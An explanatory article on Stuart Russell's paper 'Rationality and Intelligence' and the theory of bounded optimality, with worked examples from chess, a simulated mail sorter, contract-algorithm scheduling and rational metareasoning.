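# Stuart Russell's "Rationality and Intelligence" and bounded optimality

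## Four definitions of rationality and why Russell chose the last

In the paper "Rationality and Intelligence," Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that artificial intelligence research should try to build bounded-optimal programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program, running on the same machine and facing the same range of situations, would score better on average. Bounded optimality replaces an older ideal, the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action available. No physical machine can do this except in trivial environments.

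Russell published "Rationality and Intelligence" three times. The first version appeared in the proceedings of the 1995 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Montreal (ML Anthology, *IJCAI 1995*). In the same year Russell won the Computers and Thought Award, which goes to outstanding young scientists in the field (IJCAI, 1999). The journal version followed in 1997, in *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 94, pages 57–77). In 2016 Russell published a revised version, "Rationality and Intelligence: A Brief Update", as a chapter in the Springer volume *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*. It goes through the same conceptual steps and adds some later results. The mathematics is in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), which Russell wrote with Devika Subramanian, then at Cornell University.

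Russell and Subramanian suppose that AI theorists choose some property P and learn to design systems that provably have it. The theory is useful only if real systems can have P and people want systems that have it. Russell and Subramanian consider four candidates for P: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. They argue that only bounded optimality meets both conditions.

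### Agents, programs and machines

For example, a personal computer might play tournament chess against human grandmasters, with a clock running. At every tick, the computer receives an input, which Russell calls a percept. This might be the position on the board, the time left, or the fall of its flag (the lever on a chess clock that drops when a player's time is up). The computer also acts at every tick, and doing nothing counts as an action.

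An agent function specifies behaviour completely by mapping each possible sequence of percepts up to the present tick to an action at that tick. It does not specify how the action is computed. An agent program is the code, and the machine, or architecture, is the hardware that runs it, executing only a limited number of instructions per tick. Running a program l on a machine M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). If the program is still calculating when the tick ends, the action is null, and the action it eventually produces may respond to a situation from many ticks earlier.

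The environment is everything the agent interacts with. Formally, it consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule for what the agent perceives of each state. In the chess example, it includes the board, the clock and the opponent. A utility function U assigns a number to the whole history of states, for instance one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Russell and Subramanian place U outside the agent. U defines the designer's problem, and a program can score well on it without representing U internally. An environment and a utility function together make a task environment.

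The designer may not know which grandmaster the computer is going to meet. So let E be a set of environments, with a probability p(e) for each environment e in it. The value of an agent function is its average score:

V(f, E) = Σ p(e) × U(effects(f, e))

The sum is over all e in E, and effects(f, e) is the history that results when an agent with function f acts in e.

Nothing here requires the agent to reason. Russell and Subramanian start from behaviour partly to accommodate the views of researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who argued in the 1980s that machines could do the right thing without planning or logic.

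### Perfect rationality

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant so as to maximize its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. Its agent function is

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

where argmax_f picks out the function f with the highest value, from among all the agent functions there could be.

The definition is long established. Frank Ramsey formalized it in 1931, as did John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, and economists have used it to prove theorems about markets. It does not require omniscience, because the expectation depends on the agent's own beliefs, so a perfectly rational investor can still lose money. It also sets an upper bound, because no real system can score higher than f_opt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as such a bound on machine intelligence, though no computer could run it. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an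 agent that performs optimally across the class of computable environments.

Perfect rationality fails as a goal for builders because its formula does not include the machine M. The best action usually takes longer to compute than the world takes to change, and faster hardware shortens this delay without removing it. The problem arises even in chess, where the board is small and fully visible and the rules are known. In tournament chess, f_opt would always find the best move without spending too much time on it, and Russell and Subramanian claim that no possible program can do this. In *Defining Intelligence*, a talk given two decades later, Russell (2017) called perfect rationality a "nonstarter" as an objective for AI.

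### Calculative rationality

In practice, AI researchers worked with a weaker notion, calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began deliberating. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) notes that this definition requires the choice to be computable but sets no limit on computational complexity, so the computation can require arbitrarily large resources.

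Such a program for chess is easy to write. It follows the lines of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Alpha-beta search is the standard way to do this while skipping lines that cannot affect the answer. The program is correct, but Russell and Subramanian say it may take 10^50 times too long. A move due in three minutes would take 3 × 10^50 minutes, and the universe is less than 10^16 minutes old.

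On the definitions above, this program's agent function produces one null action per tick and continues to do so after its flag falls and it loses the game. Nothing in the code responds to the flag, so the program does not play perfect chess, even slowly.

The argument for calculative rationality is that real systems have it, including programs that evaluate influence diagrams (graphs combining probabilities, decisions and payoffs) and some planning programs. Researchers took this as a sign that such systems could, in principle, do the right thing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted the young field to work out what machines could do in principle before what they could do in practice, and Russell and Subramanian think that was probably the right order at the time. This approach led researchers to write a calculatively rational program first and then speed it up with shortcuts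 and approximations.

This programme began before computer scientists had proved how hard the underlying problems are. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz pointed to probabilistic inference in densely connected networks, which medical problems often require. This inference is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested limiting the complexity of the environment until calculative and perfect rationality coincide. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil strongly opposed this.

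Russell and Subramanian also object, more tentatively, to the speeding-up method. They believe that simple calculatively rational designs may be poor starting points for finding the best program on a real machine, though they admit they have not proved this. Their case against the definition itself does not depend on this belief. A system can be calculatively rational and still useless, so nobody should want the property for its own sake.

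### Metalevel rationality

The natural fix is to take into account the resources an agent uses to think. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action they lead to. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality, as distinct from type I, or perfect rationality, and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

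Horvitz worked through an example from intensive care. A patient has breathing trouble, and a computer must estimate the probability of some condition before it recommends a costly treatment. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the patient struggles to breathe in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate at each moment by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the computer should stop when it peaks.

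The same calculation can choose between methods. In the example, a random simulation reaches the higher peak under moderate time pressure. When the patient's condition worsens and the discount becomes steeper, a rougher method that improves quickly at the start reaches the higher peak instead. Horvitz drew these curves as illustrations, not from measurements.

The scheme works here because the computer has only a few methods to compare and already has the curves for each. It is harder to apply to chess, where the computations are expansions of nodes in the game tree, each of which examines a particular continuation. Of all the sequences of expansions that finish within the time limit for a move, a type II agent would carry out the one that selects the best move. Often a very short sequence would be enough, but the agent has to find it. This metalevel problem is often harder than choosing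 a move, and solving it takes time from the same limit. Good proposed a metalevel procedure for chess that was simple and nearly practical, but by Russell and Subramanian's account it was far from optimal.

Adding a further level to manage the metalevel starts a regress, which *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) expresses algebraically. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π and C(π) the utility lost in evaluating it. A perfectly rational agent maximizes U(π), and a metalevel-rational agent maximizes U(π) − C(π). If we call that difference U′(π), the agent has to maximize U′(π), which is a problem of the original kind, and evaluating U′(π) loses a further C′(π). By the reasoning that introduced C, the agent should maximize U′(π) − C′(π) instead, and this step can be repeated without end.

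The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the same regress with the decision of how much to save for retirement. A person can choose a sum, choose a method for choosing the sum, or choose a method for choosing that method. Some theorists answer that the sequence of problems converges to a limit, and that a rational agent takes the best option in the limit problem. Others prove that from some level upwards, rational deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that bounded agents face such problems, because each level takes more effort to solve than the one below, while the benefit of adding levels soon fades.

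Horvitz had seen the difficulty in 1987, and noted that designers would have to cap metalevel effort by experience or rule of thumb. Such caps work, for example in chess programs that limit how far they look ahead. But a rule-of-thumb cap is not optimal by the standard of metalevel rationality, so the definition doesn't help designers choose which cap to build in.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian trace the problem to the set over which each definition optimizes. Perfect rationality optimizes over all agent functions, and metalevel rationality over all deliberations, but there may be no program that behaves as either definition requires. Designers control actions and computations only indirectly, through the programs they write, so the definition should optimize over programs instead.

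An agent function is feasible for a machine M if some program on M produces it:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

L_M is the set of all programs that M can run. Feasibility is much stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, but it is feasible on M only if a program in L_M returns the output at the time step when it is due. For example, exhaustive search can compute the best move in any chess position, but a personal computer can't do so in every position before the player's time runs out.

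The bounded-optimal program for machine M and environments E is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where V(l, M, E) is the value of the agent function that l produces when it runs on M.

Such a program must exist because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, each program has some average score, and a finite list of numbers has a largest member. If several programs tie for the highest score, any of them is optimal. For a chess computer with eight megabytes of program memory, which is 2^26 bits, the number of possible programs is 2^(2^26), a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions. There is no such guarantee for perfect rationality, because f_opt may be well defined and still lie outside Feasible(M).

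Optimizing over programs also stops the regress. V(l, M, E) scores what happens on the board. Time the program spends deciding what to think about comes off the same clock as time spent looking ahead, so the final result already reflects the time used at every level of deliberation, and no separate penalty for computation is needed. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes between approaches to bounded rationality that add a penalty for resource use to the objective and those that look for the best solution within a restricted class. Metalevel rationality fits the first description, and bounded optimality fits the second.

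Bounded optimality requires a machine to do only what some program on that machine can do. The regress does move to the designer, who also has limited time and may never find l_opt, but this is not an objection to the standard.

Under this definition, the best program for one machine may be a poor one for a faster machine or for a game with a shorter time limit. Russell and Subramanian later define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, that depends less on the particular machine.

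Choosing among programs can also change which behaviour counts as best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both would gain from cooperating. If unbounded players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium strategy is to betray. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple automata whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as, in effect, a bounded optimality result that limits memory instead of speed.

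### Whether a single move can be rational

Russell drew a stronger conclusion in the 2017 talk, saying that for a bounded system there is "no notion of rational action that makes sense". Asking for one means asking what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do, and that question has no answer. We can only ask which configuration of the agent would do best on average over the decisions it will face.

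Even the best program for a given chess computer will sometimes make a move that a stronger player immediately sees is a blunder. Philosophers and economists disagree about how to judge such a move, and Thorstad compares their answers. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that the rational thing is to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the blunder rational. Thorstad prefers to judge the action and the procedure separately, so that a sound procedure can produce an irrational act.

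Russell's denial is stronger than the formulas justify. f_opt still defines a best action for each situation, and one can measure how far a given move falls short of it. The formulas show only that "take the best action" cannot serve as the specification of a machine that lacks the time to find that action, which is enough for someone choosing which program to install.

### Simon, Good and Horvitz

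Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, and observed that solving chess exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His alternative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, was satisficing, which means examining options until one reaches a preset aspiration level, then taking it. A satisficing chess player might accept the first move that promises to win a pawn safely. Russell and Subramanian value this as a description of how real people and firms behave, but find no general prescription for designers in it. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the design around it stayed fixed, whereas bounded optimality lets the whole program vary.

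Good had remarked as early as 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good and Simon may have had in mind agent designs that limit the time and effort of deliberation in general, which would be close to bounded optimality. But Good and Simon discuss how to find the right deliberation for one decision. Type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide only when a designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

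The phrase "bounded optimality" comes from Horvitz's 1987 paper, where it is the last of three desirable properties of a system with limited resources. There it means that the system selects the available inference strategy with the greatest value for the problem at hand. Because the system makes this choice separately for each problem, this sense is still close to metalevel rationality. On a web page titled *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz defines the term more broadly, as the best expected utility over a whole sequence of challenges given the system's hardware, and traces this sense to the 1987 paper too.

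Russell and Eric Wefald defined rationality in terms of programs in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, where an agent is bounded-optimal if its program solves the optimization problem set by its architecture. According to David Furcy's (1999) summary of the opening chapter, they criticized both logicians and decision theorists for judging the action that reasoning recommends and leaving out the process of deliberating and acting that leads to it.

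Russell and Subramanian gave the formal definitions in 1995 and made three claims. They expected little dispute that bounded optimality is desirable in real systems. They were less sure of their proposal to characterize AI as the study of bounded optimality, which "may, or may not, stand the test of time". They still had to demonstrate the other claim, that people can construct provably bounded-optimal programs. They could not identify l_opt, the bounded-optimal program, for chess on an eight-megabyte computer, so they turned to machines and tasks simple enough for a proof.

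## How a bounded-optimal program is found and proved best

Russell and Subramanian used a mail-sorting machine as their example. The machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has acted on the current one. Engineers had already built sorters of this kind, including one that read the codes with a single neural network on a chip.

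Mail is easier to analyse than chess because each letter is a separate problem. Russell and Subramanian call such a task episodic. Each episode ends with an action, after which the environment resets to a random state. The total utility is the sum of the episodes' utilities. A program that does better on the average letter therefore does better on a whole day's mail, so a proof about one episode applies to the entire task.

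Each of the machine's programs is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, each of which examines the input and recommends an action. The proofs use only a procedure's run time t and its quality q, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation at the start of an episode. The machine runs the procedures one after another on the same input. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, it takes the action recommended by the finished procedure with the highest q. In a mail sorter, the procedures could be neural networks of different sizes, with the larger ones slower and more accurate.

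Which sequence is bounded-optimal depends on how the value of an action changes with time.

### Three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian use an example with three procedures:

- r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the deadline is fixed and the designer knows it, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With six seconds available, that is r2. Running r1 first would make r2 miss the deadline.

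A single procedure is also best if there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount c, as when a taxi is waiting. Every procedure the machine runs adds time, but it uses only one recommendation, so the designer should pick the procedure with the highest value of q − ct. If c is 0.05, this is r3, which scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

Sequences become useful when the deadline is uncertain and the designer knows only the probability P(t) that it arrives by time t. The machine receives a signal, called a herald, when the deadline arrives, and can still act then. For the mail sorter, the herald is the arrival of the next letter. Russell and Subramanian leave out the case without a herald, which they illustrate with a researcher who keeps improving a paper and risks being scooped.

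Let T_i be the time when the i-th procedure in a sequence finishes, and let Q_i be the highest quality among the first i procedures. A sequence s of m procedures has the value

V(s) = Σ [P(T_{i+1}) − P(T_i)] × Q_i

The sum runs from i = 1 to m, and P(T_{m+1}) counts as 1. Each term multiplies the probability that the deadline falls between two finishing times by the quality of the answer available in that interval.

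In the example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The sequence r1r2 has no answer for the first two seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 for the next five, and an answer of quality 0.5 for the last three. Its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding r3 at the end changes nothing, because r3 would finish at 14 seconds, after the latest possible deadline.

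But r2 alone also scores 0.25, since it finishes after five seconds and provides an answer of quality 0.5 for the other half of the interval. The sequence is bounded-optimal, as Russell and Subramanian write, but it only ties with r2 alone. Running r1 first provides an answer while r2 is working, which adds 0.2 × 5/10 = 0.10, but it also delays r2 by two seconds, which subtracts 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.10.

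Raising r1's quality from 0.2 to 0.3, a change that is not in the paper, breaks the tie. Running r1 first then adds 0.15 and still subtracts 0.10.

| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value if r1 has quality 0.2 | Value if r1 has quality 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| r2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| r1r2 | 2, 7 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| r1r3 | 2, 9 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

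With the better r1, the sequence r1r2 beats any procedure run alone. The machine's speed is unchanged, so the gain comes entirely from having a rough answer ready in case the deadline is early.

### Constructing the best sequence

With three procedures, a designer can check every sequence by hand. For larger sets, Russell and Subramanian begin by ruling out most of the possibilities.

Suppose a sequence runs a worse procedure immediately after a better one. The machine will never use the worse answer, so removing the worse procedure loses nothing and lets everything after it finish sooner. Some optimal sequence must therefore run its procedures in increasing order of quality. By a similar argument, a procedure should never come before one that is both faster and better. Adding a better procedure at the end does no harm, because the machine keeps its earlier answer until the new one is ready.

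Ordering by quality still leaves 2^n candidate sequences for n procedures. Russell and Subramanian search them by dynamic programming, a technique that builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. They number the procedures in order of quality and fill in a table, in which S(i, t) is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure r_i at time t:

S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) × (1 − P(t))]

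When k = 0, there is no earlier procedure, and the value and quality are both zero. When r_i finishes, the quality of the available answer rises from q_k to q_i. This increase counts only if the deadline has not yet arrived, which has probability 1 − P(t). In the original example, S(1, 2) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Running r2 next gives S(2, 7) = 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same value as before.

The algorithm takes time O(n²L), where L is the total run time of all the procedures, in time steps. For 40 procedures with run times of 1 to 40 steps, L is 820 and n²L is about 1.3 million, while 2^40 is about a trillion. Using shorter time steps increases L, so the algorithm takes longer. For some common distributions of the deadline, the time doesn't depend on L. If the deadline is exponentially distributed, for example, finding the best sequence takes only O(n²) time.

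Russell and Subramanian did not settle how hard the general problem is. They cite John Binder's result that any algorithm that can only look up P(t) one value at a time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case to find the exact optimum. Standard rounding methods give an approximate solution in polynomial time.

### The simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter with 40 networks, whose run times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, to see how much a sequence could gain in practice. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a zip code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. Each letter scored 1 if sorted correctly and 0 if misdirected. The machine could also send a letter to a reject bin, which took no time, so it always had an action available when the next letter came early.

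They compared four policies: the optimal sequence from their algorithm, the best single network, and two rules of thumb that an engineer might use. One rule chose the network that would finish before the next letter arrived in 50% of cases, and the other used 90%.

Both the optimal sequence and the best single network did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% higher. The 90% rule did badly when letters arrived every three seconds or faster, but caught up with the best single network when they came more slowly. The 50% rule matched the best single network when letters came every two seconds or faster, but fell far behind once the average gap exceeded five seconds.

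When letters arrive slowly, a sequence of networks outperforms the best single network mainly by rejecting fewer letters. At that pace, almost any network that finishes is accurate, but a quick network at the front of the sequence handles the occasional letter that is closely followed by another. Russell and Subramanian tested this by keeping the average gap between letters at 20 seconds and making the gaps more variable. The sequence's score hardly changed, while its lead over the best single network grew. They concluded that an agent in an unpredictable environment should have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

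The 7% gain required no extra hardware, but it depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed. Real networks might improve more slowly with run time, or make errors that the curve does not capture. The theorem that no fixed sequence of the given procedures can do better holds for any set of qualities and run times.

### Learning the procedures

So far the designer has had a set of procedures and known the exact quality of each. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn both from examples. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm produces one procedure and an estimate of its quality. The designer then gives the estimates to the construction algorithm.

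Two kinds of error can make the resulting program l worse than l_opt, the best program for the machine. A learned procedure may fall short of the best one with the same run time, by at most ε. The estimate of its quality may also be wrong, by at most ε_q. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with high probability,

V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The estimation error counts twice because the algorithm may overrate the sequence it chooses and underrate a better one. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the program loses at most 0.04.

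They put the probability at more than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in l_opt, δ is the chance that a single procedure misses its bound, and δ_q is the chance that a single estimate does. This figure seems slightly too high. The construction algorithm chooses among all n learned procedures, and overrating any of them could lead to a wrong choice, so δ_q should be multiplied by n instead of m. The correction doesn't affect the main point that more training examples bring the program as close to l_opt as the designer wants.

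The theorem applies only to classes of procedures that an algorithm can learn without assumptions about the environment. The designer must also know the run times and the distribution of deadlines in advance. Russell and Subramanian expected similar bounds to hold when the designer estimates these as well, but left that work for later.

### When the machine changes

An obvious objection to bounded optimality is that it depends on the machine, as the three-procedure example shows. On the original machine, r3 alone scores 0.21, less than r1r2. On a machine twice as fast, r3 finishes in 3.5 seconds and scores 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, the best possible score, while r1r2 scores only 0.375. A theorem about the original machine would no longer apply after a processor upgrade.

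Computer scientists faced the same difficulty when comparing ordinary algorithms, and solved it with O() notation. An algorithm is O(n log n) if its run time on any large enough input of size n is at most some constant times n log n. Machine speed and small programming tricks affect only the constant. Replacing an O(n²) sorting method with an O(n log n) one is therefore an advance, but using a slightly faster instruction to double a number is not.

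Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) in the same spirit. Let kM be a version of machine M that is k times faster, or has k times more memory. Let V*(l, M, n, E) be the lowest score of program l on M in any environment in E of complexity n. Then l is ABO on M if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀. An ABO program may lose to a rival on the same machine, but it would match or beat every rival if it alone had a machine k times faster. The same k has to work against all rivals and at all complexities above n₀.

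The constant k applies to the machine rather than to the time allowed because these programs determine when they stop, so a program given k times as long might not use the extra time.

An average-case version of the definition compares expected scores and drops the condition on n. By that definition, r3 alone is ABO in the example, because on a machine only 9% faster it would reach 0.25, the best score on the original machine. But r1 alone is not ABO, because its score can never exceed 0.2, however fast the machine is.

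Ordinary algorithm analysis is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. In some tasks, a wrong answer scores nothing and a correct answer scores less the longer it takes. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program is asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO) for such a task exactly when its worst-case run time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Under the weaker definition, two ABO programs can perform very differently on someone's actual machine. Russell and Subramanian accept this drawback as long as k isn't enormous.

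### One program for every deadline

A program that is ABO for one distribution of deadlines may be unsuitable for another. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask whether one program can be ABO however the value of an action changes with time, as long as the ranking of the actions stays the same. They call such a program universal and build one from programs for fixed deadlines.

The designer picks a time step shorter than any procedure and finds the best program for a deadline of one step, then for two, four, eight and so on. The universal program runs these programs in order. In the original example, the step is one second, and no procedure finishes in that time. The best program is r1 for deadlines of two and four seconds, and r3 for eight. The universal program therefore starts with a program that does nothing, then runs r1, r1 again, and r3.

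On a machine four times faster than the original, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, r1r2 takes 2 seconds to reach quality 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. The universal program's answer is at least as good at every moment, so the program scores at least as well for any distribution of deadlines.

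The factor of four comes from an earlier scheduling method by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein, for algorithms that must know their run time in advance. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) explains how running such an algorithm repeatedly, for 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, makes it usable when the deadline is unknown. The worst moment for a deadline is just before a run finishes. Just before 31 seconds, for example, the 16-second run is almost complete, but the longest finished run lasted only 8 seconds. The ratio of 31 to 8 is nearly four, and it gets closer to four as the runs grow longer.

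Growth rates other than doubling are worse. If each run is c times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches c²/(c − 1), which is 4.5 for both c = 1.5 and c = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, found the best schedules for a single processor, and Bernstein and colleagues credit them with proving that no schedule achieves a ratio below four. The best ratio falls to about 2.6 with two processors and approaches one as more are added.

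Information about the deadline also helps. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) describe schedules that keep the worst-case guarantee of 4 but do better when a prediction is right. A correct prediction of the exact deadline reduces the ratio to 2, because the designer can time the longest run to finish then. If the deadline comes slightly earlier than predicted, the ratio goes back to almost 4. If the designer knows only the deadline's probability distribution, the ratio, computed from averages, is at most about 2.77. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) look for schedules that keep the best worst-case ratio but lose less when a prediction is somewhat wrong.

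For universal programs, the required speed-up is a factor of four only if each component is exactly optimal for its own deadline. If the components are only asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO), it is four times the largest of their speed-up constants.

A universal program also has to stop at the right time. When the deadline is uncertain, a herald signals when to stop. If each unit of time instead lowers utility by a fixed amount, there is no signal, and the designer must give the program a target quality at which to stop. The right target depends on how fast utility falls, so the program still needs one piece of information about the task.

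Russell and Subramanian also built universal programs for the mail sorter, using networks whose accuracy rose more slowly with run time. At each arrival rate, the universal program on a machine four times faster sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the program optimal for that rate did on the original machine. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show how much worse a universal program performs than the best program on equal hardware. That difference is easy to calculate in the three-procedure example. With the deadline uniform over ten seconds, the universal program scores about 0.55 on the faster machine and the best program about 0.58. On the original machine, the universal program scores only 0.16, against 0.25 for the best program, because r3 would not finish until 11 seconds had passed.

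### What remains unproved

None of these theorems covers chess, because the moves in a game are not separate episodes. Each move affects the positions that follow and uses time that the player may need later. Without computational limits, a designer can use the Bellman equation to build the best policy for such a task by finding the best action in each state. The short forum post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* points out that this method fails when computation is limited. A proof for chess would therefore have to compare whole programs over whole games.

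The proofs also depend on the machine being limited to running a fixed sequence of procedures and treating each one as a black box. A sorter that checked each letter and sent the untidy ones to a larger network might beat the optimal sequence, but the theorem does not cover such programs. The results also do not cover procedures that build on each other's output, which Russell and Subramanian list as a problem for further research.

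They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer classes of programs, and placed more hope in asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO). They speculated, without proof, that ABO designs would stay much the same over a wide range of machines, as long as the machine was neither so small that a slight change in speed altered the best design nor so powerful that it could compute perfect decisions.

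Learning inside the agent raises a further difficulty. In the theorem about learned procedures, a separate algorithm does the learning and the finished program stays fixed. An agent that learns as it works may change the situations it meets later, which breaks the assumption that every episode comes from the same distribution. If its memory is too small to hold a program that works well throughout its life, there may be no stable best program. Russell and Subramanian suggest that such an agent would have to plan over a shorter horizon and keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

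## Bounded optimality in agent design, and its limits

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995, presents AI as the design of rational agents. AI researchers had previously called an agent intelligent if, given a goal in logical form, it produced a plan certain to achieve that goal. In the 2017 talk, Russell explained that this definition was wrong because nothing in the real world is certain and goals conflict. For example, nobody wants to reach a destination if it means dying on the way. Maximizing expected utility accounts for both uncertainty and trade-offs.

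The textbook defines a rational agent in terms of perfect rationality, which ignores the computational limits of the machine running the agent. It presents bounded optimality as a possible goal for the field rather than a method readers can apply.

Hüllermeier and colleagues apply the definition of bounded optimality directly to automated machine learning, in which software chooses a learning algorithm and its settings for a given set of data. They liken a bounded-optimal program to the predictor with the lowest average error among those a learning algorithm can represent. That predictor may still be wrong about a particular case. Here the limit is on what the predictor can express. Time becomes the limit when the software chooses which algorithms to try, because each trial requires training a model. One tool, auto-sklearn, starts with algorithms that did well on earlier data. Another, ML-Plan,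 decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools make such decisions optimally.

Other researchers take only the general idea that thinking uses resources. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, draws on Simon to argue that today's AI agents must decide how much computation, money and human attention to devote to making decisions. Foster does not define a set of programs or a score for comparing them, so there is nothing to optimize in Russell's sense.

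### Choosing what to compute

Designers have made more use of rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald developed before the 1995 paper. In the talk, Russell objected to treating AI as a collection of algorithms, with one for chess, another for three-player games and another for backgammon. People learn all these games without an engineer supplying a new algorithm each time. Russell wanted one general procedure that estimates the value of each possible computation and performs the most valuable one. A chess player using it would not work out how to win after a foolish reply, because the opponent is unlikely to make it.

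The procedure treats a computation as an action that changes what the agent believes about its options. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus the utility lost in performing it. The agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has positive value, it stops and acts.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives a model that makes this easy to calculate. An agent must choose between options A and B, where a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so B is also worth 0.5 on average. The agent can simulate option B before choosing, but each simulation subtracts 0.01 from its payoff. After s successes in n simulations, B's expected value is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

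The first simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If it succeeds, B's expected value rises to 2/3 and the agent chooses B. If it fails, B's expected value drops to 1/3 and the agent chooses A, which is still worth 1/2. The expected value of the decision is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12

This is about 0.083 more than the agent would get by choosing immediately. After subtracting the utility lost by running the simulation, the gain is about 0.073, so the agent should run it.

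Suppose the first simulation of B succeeds. A second success would raise B to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, level with A. B would be at least as good as A either way, so the second simulation cannot improve the choice by itself, and an agent that looks only one computation ahead will stop here.

The agent should continue, because a failure would make a third simulation worthwhile. The third result would then move the estimate for B to either 3/5 or 2/5, with equal probability, and improve the decision by 0.05 on average. The second simulation fails with probability 1/3, so this plan adds about 0.0167. Running the simulations subtracts 0.01 + 0.01/3, or about 0.0133, on average, so the agent gains about 0.003 by continuing.

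Hay and colleagues prove that one-step lookahead can stop computing too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. They also prove that if A is worth λ and each simulation reduces utility by c, the optimal policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 22 in this example.

Some problems have no such maximum. If B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3 and simulations take little enough computation, the optimal policy keeps simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Results could alternate for any number of simulations before that happens, although the average number is finite.

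### Early experiments

Finding the optimal policy usually takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues tested approximations. Their "blinkered" policy considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time. On problems with 25 options, it outperformed every other policy they tried across a wide range of penalties per simulation. One-step lookahead stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached the point where no single result could change its choice.

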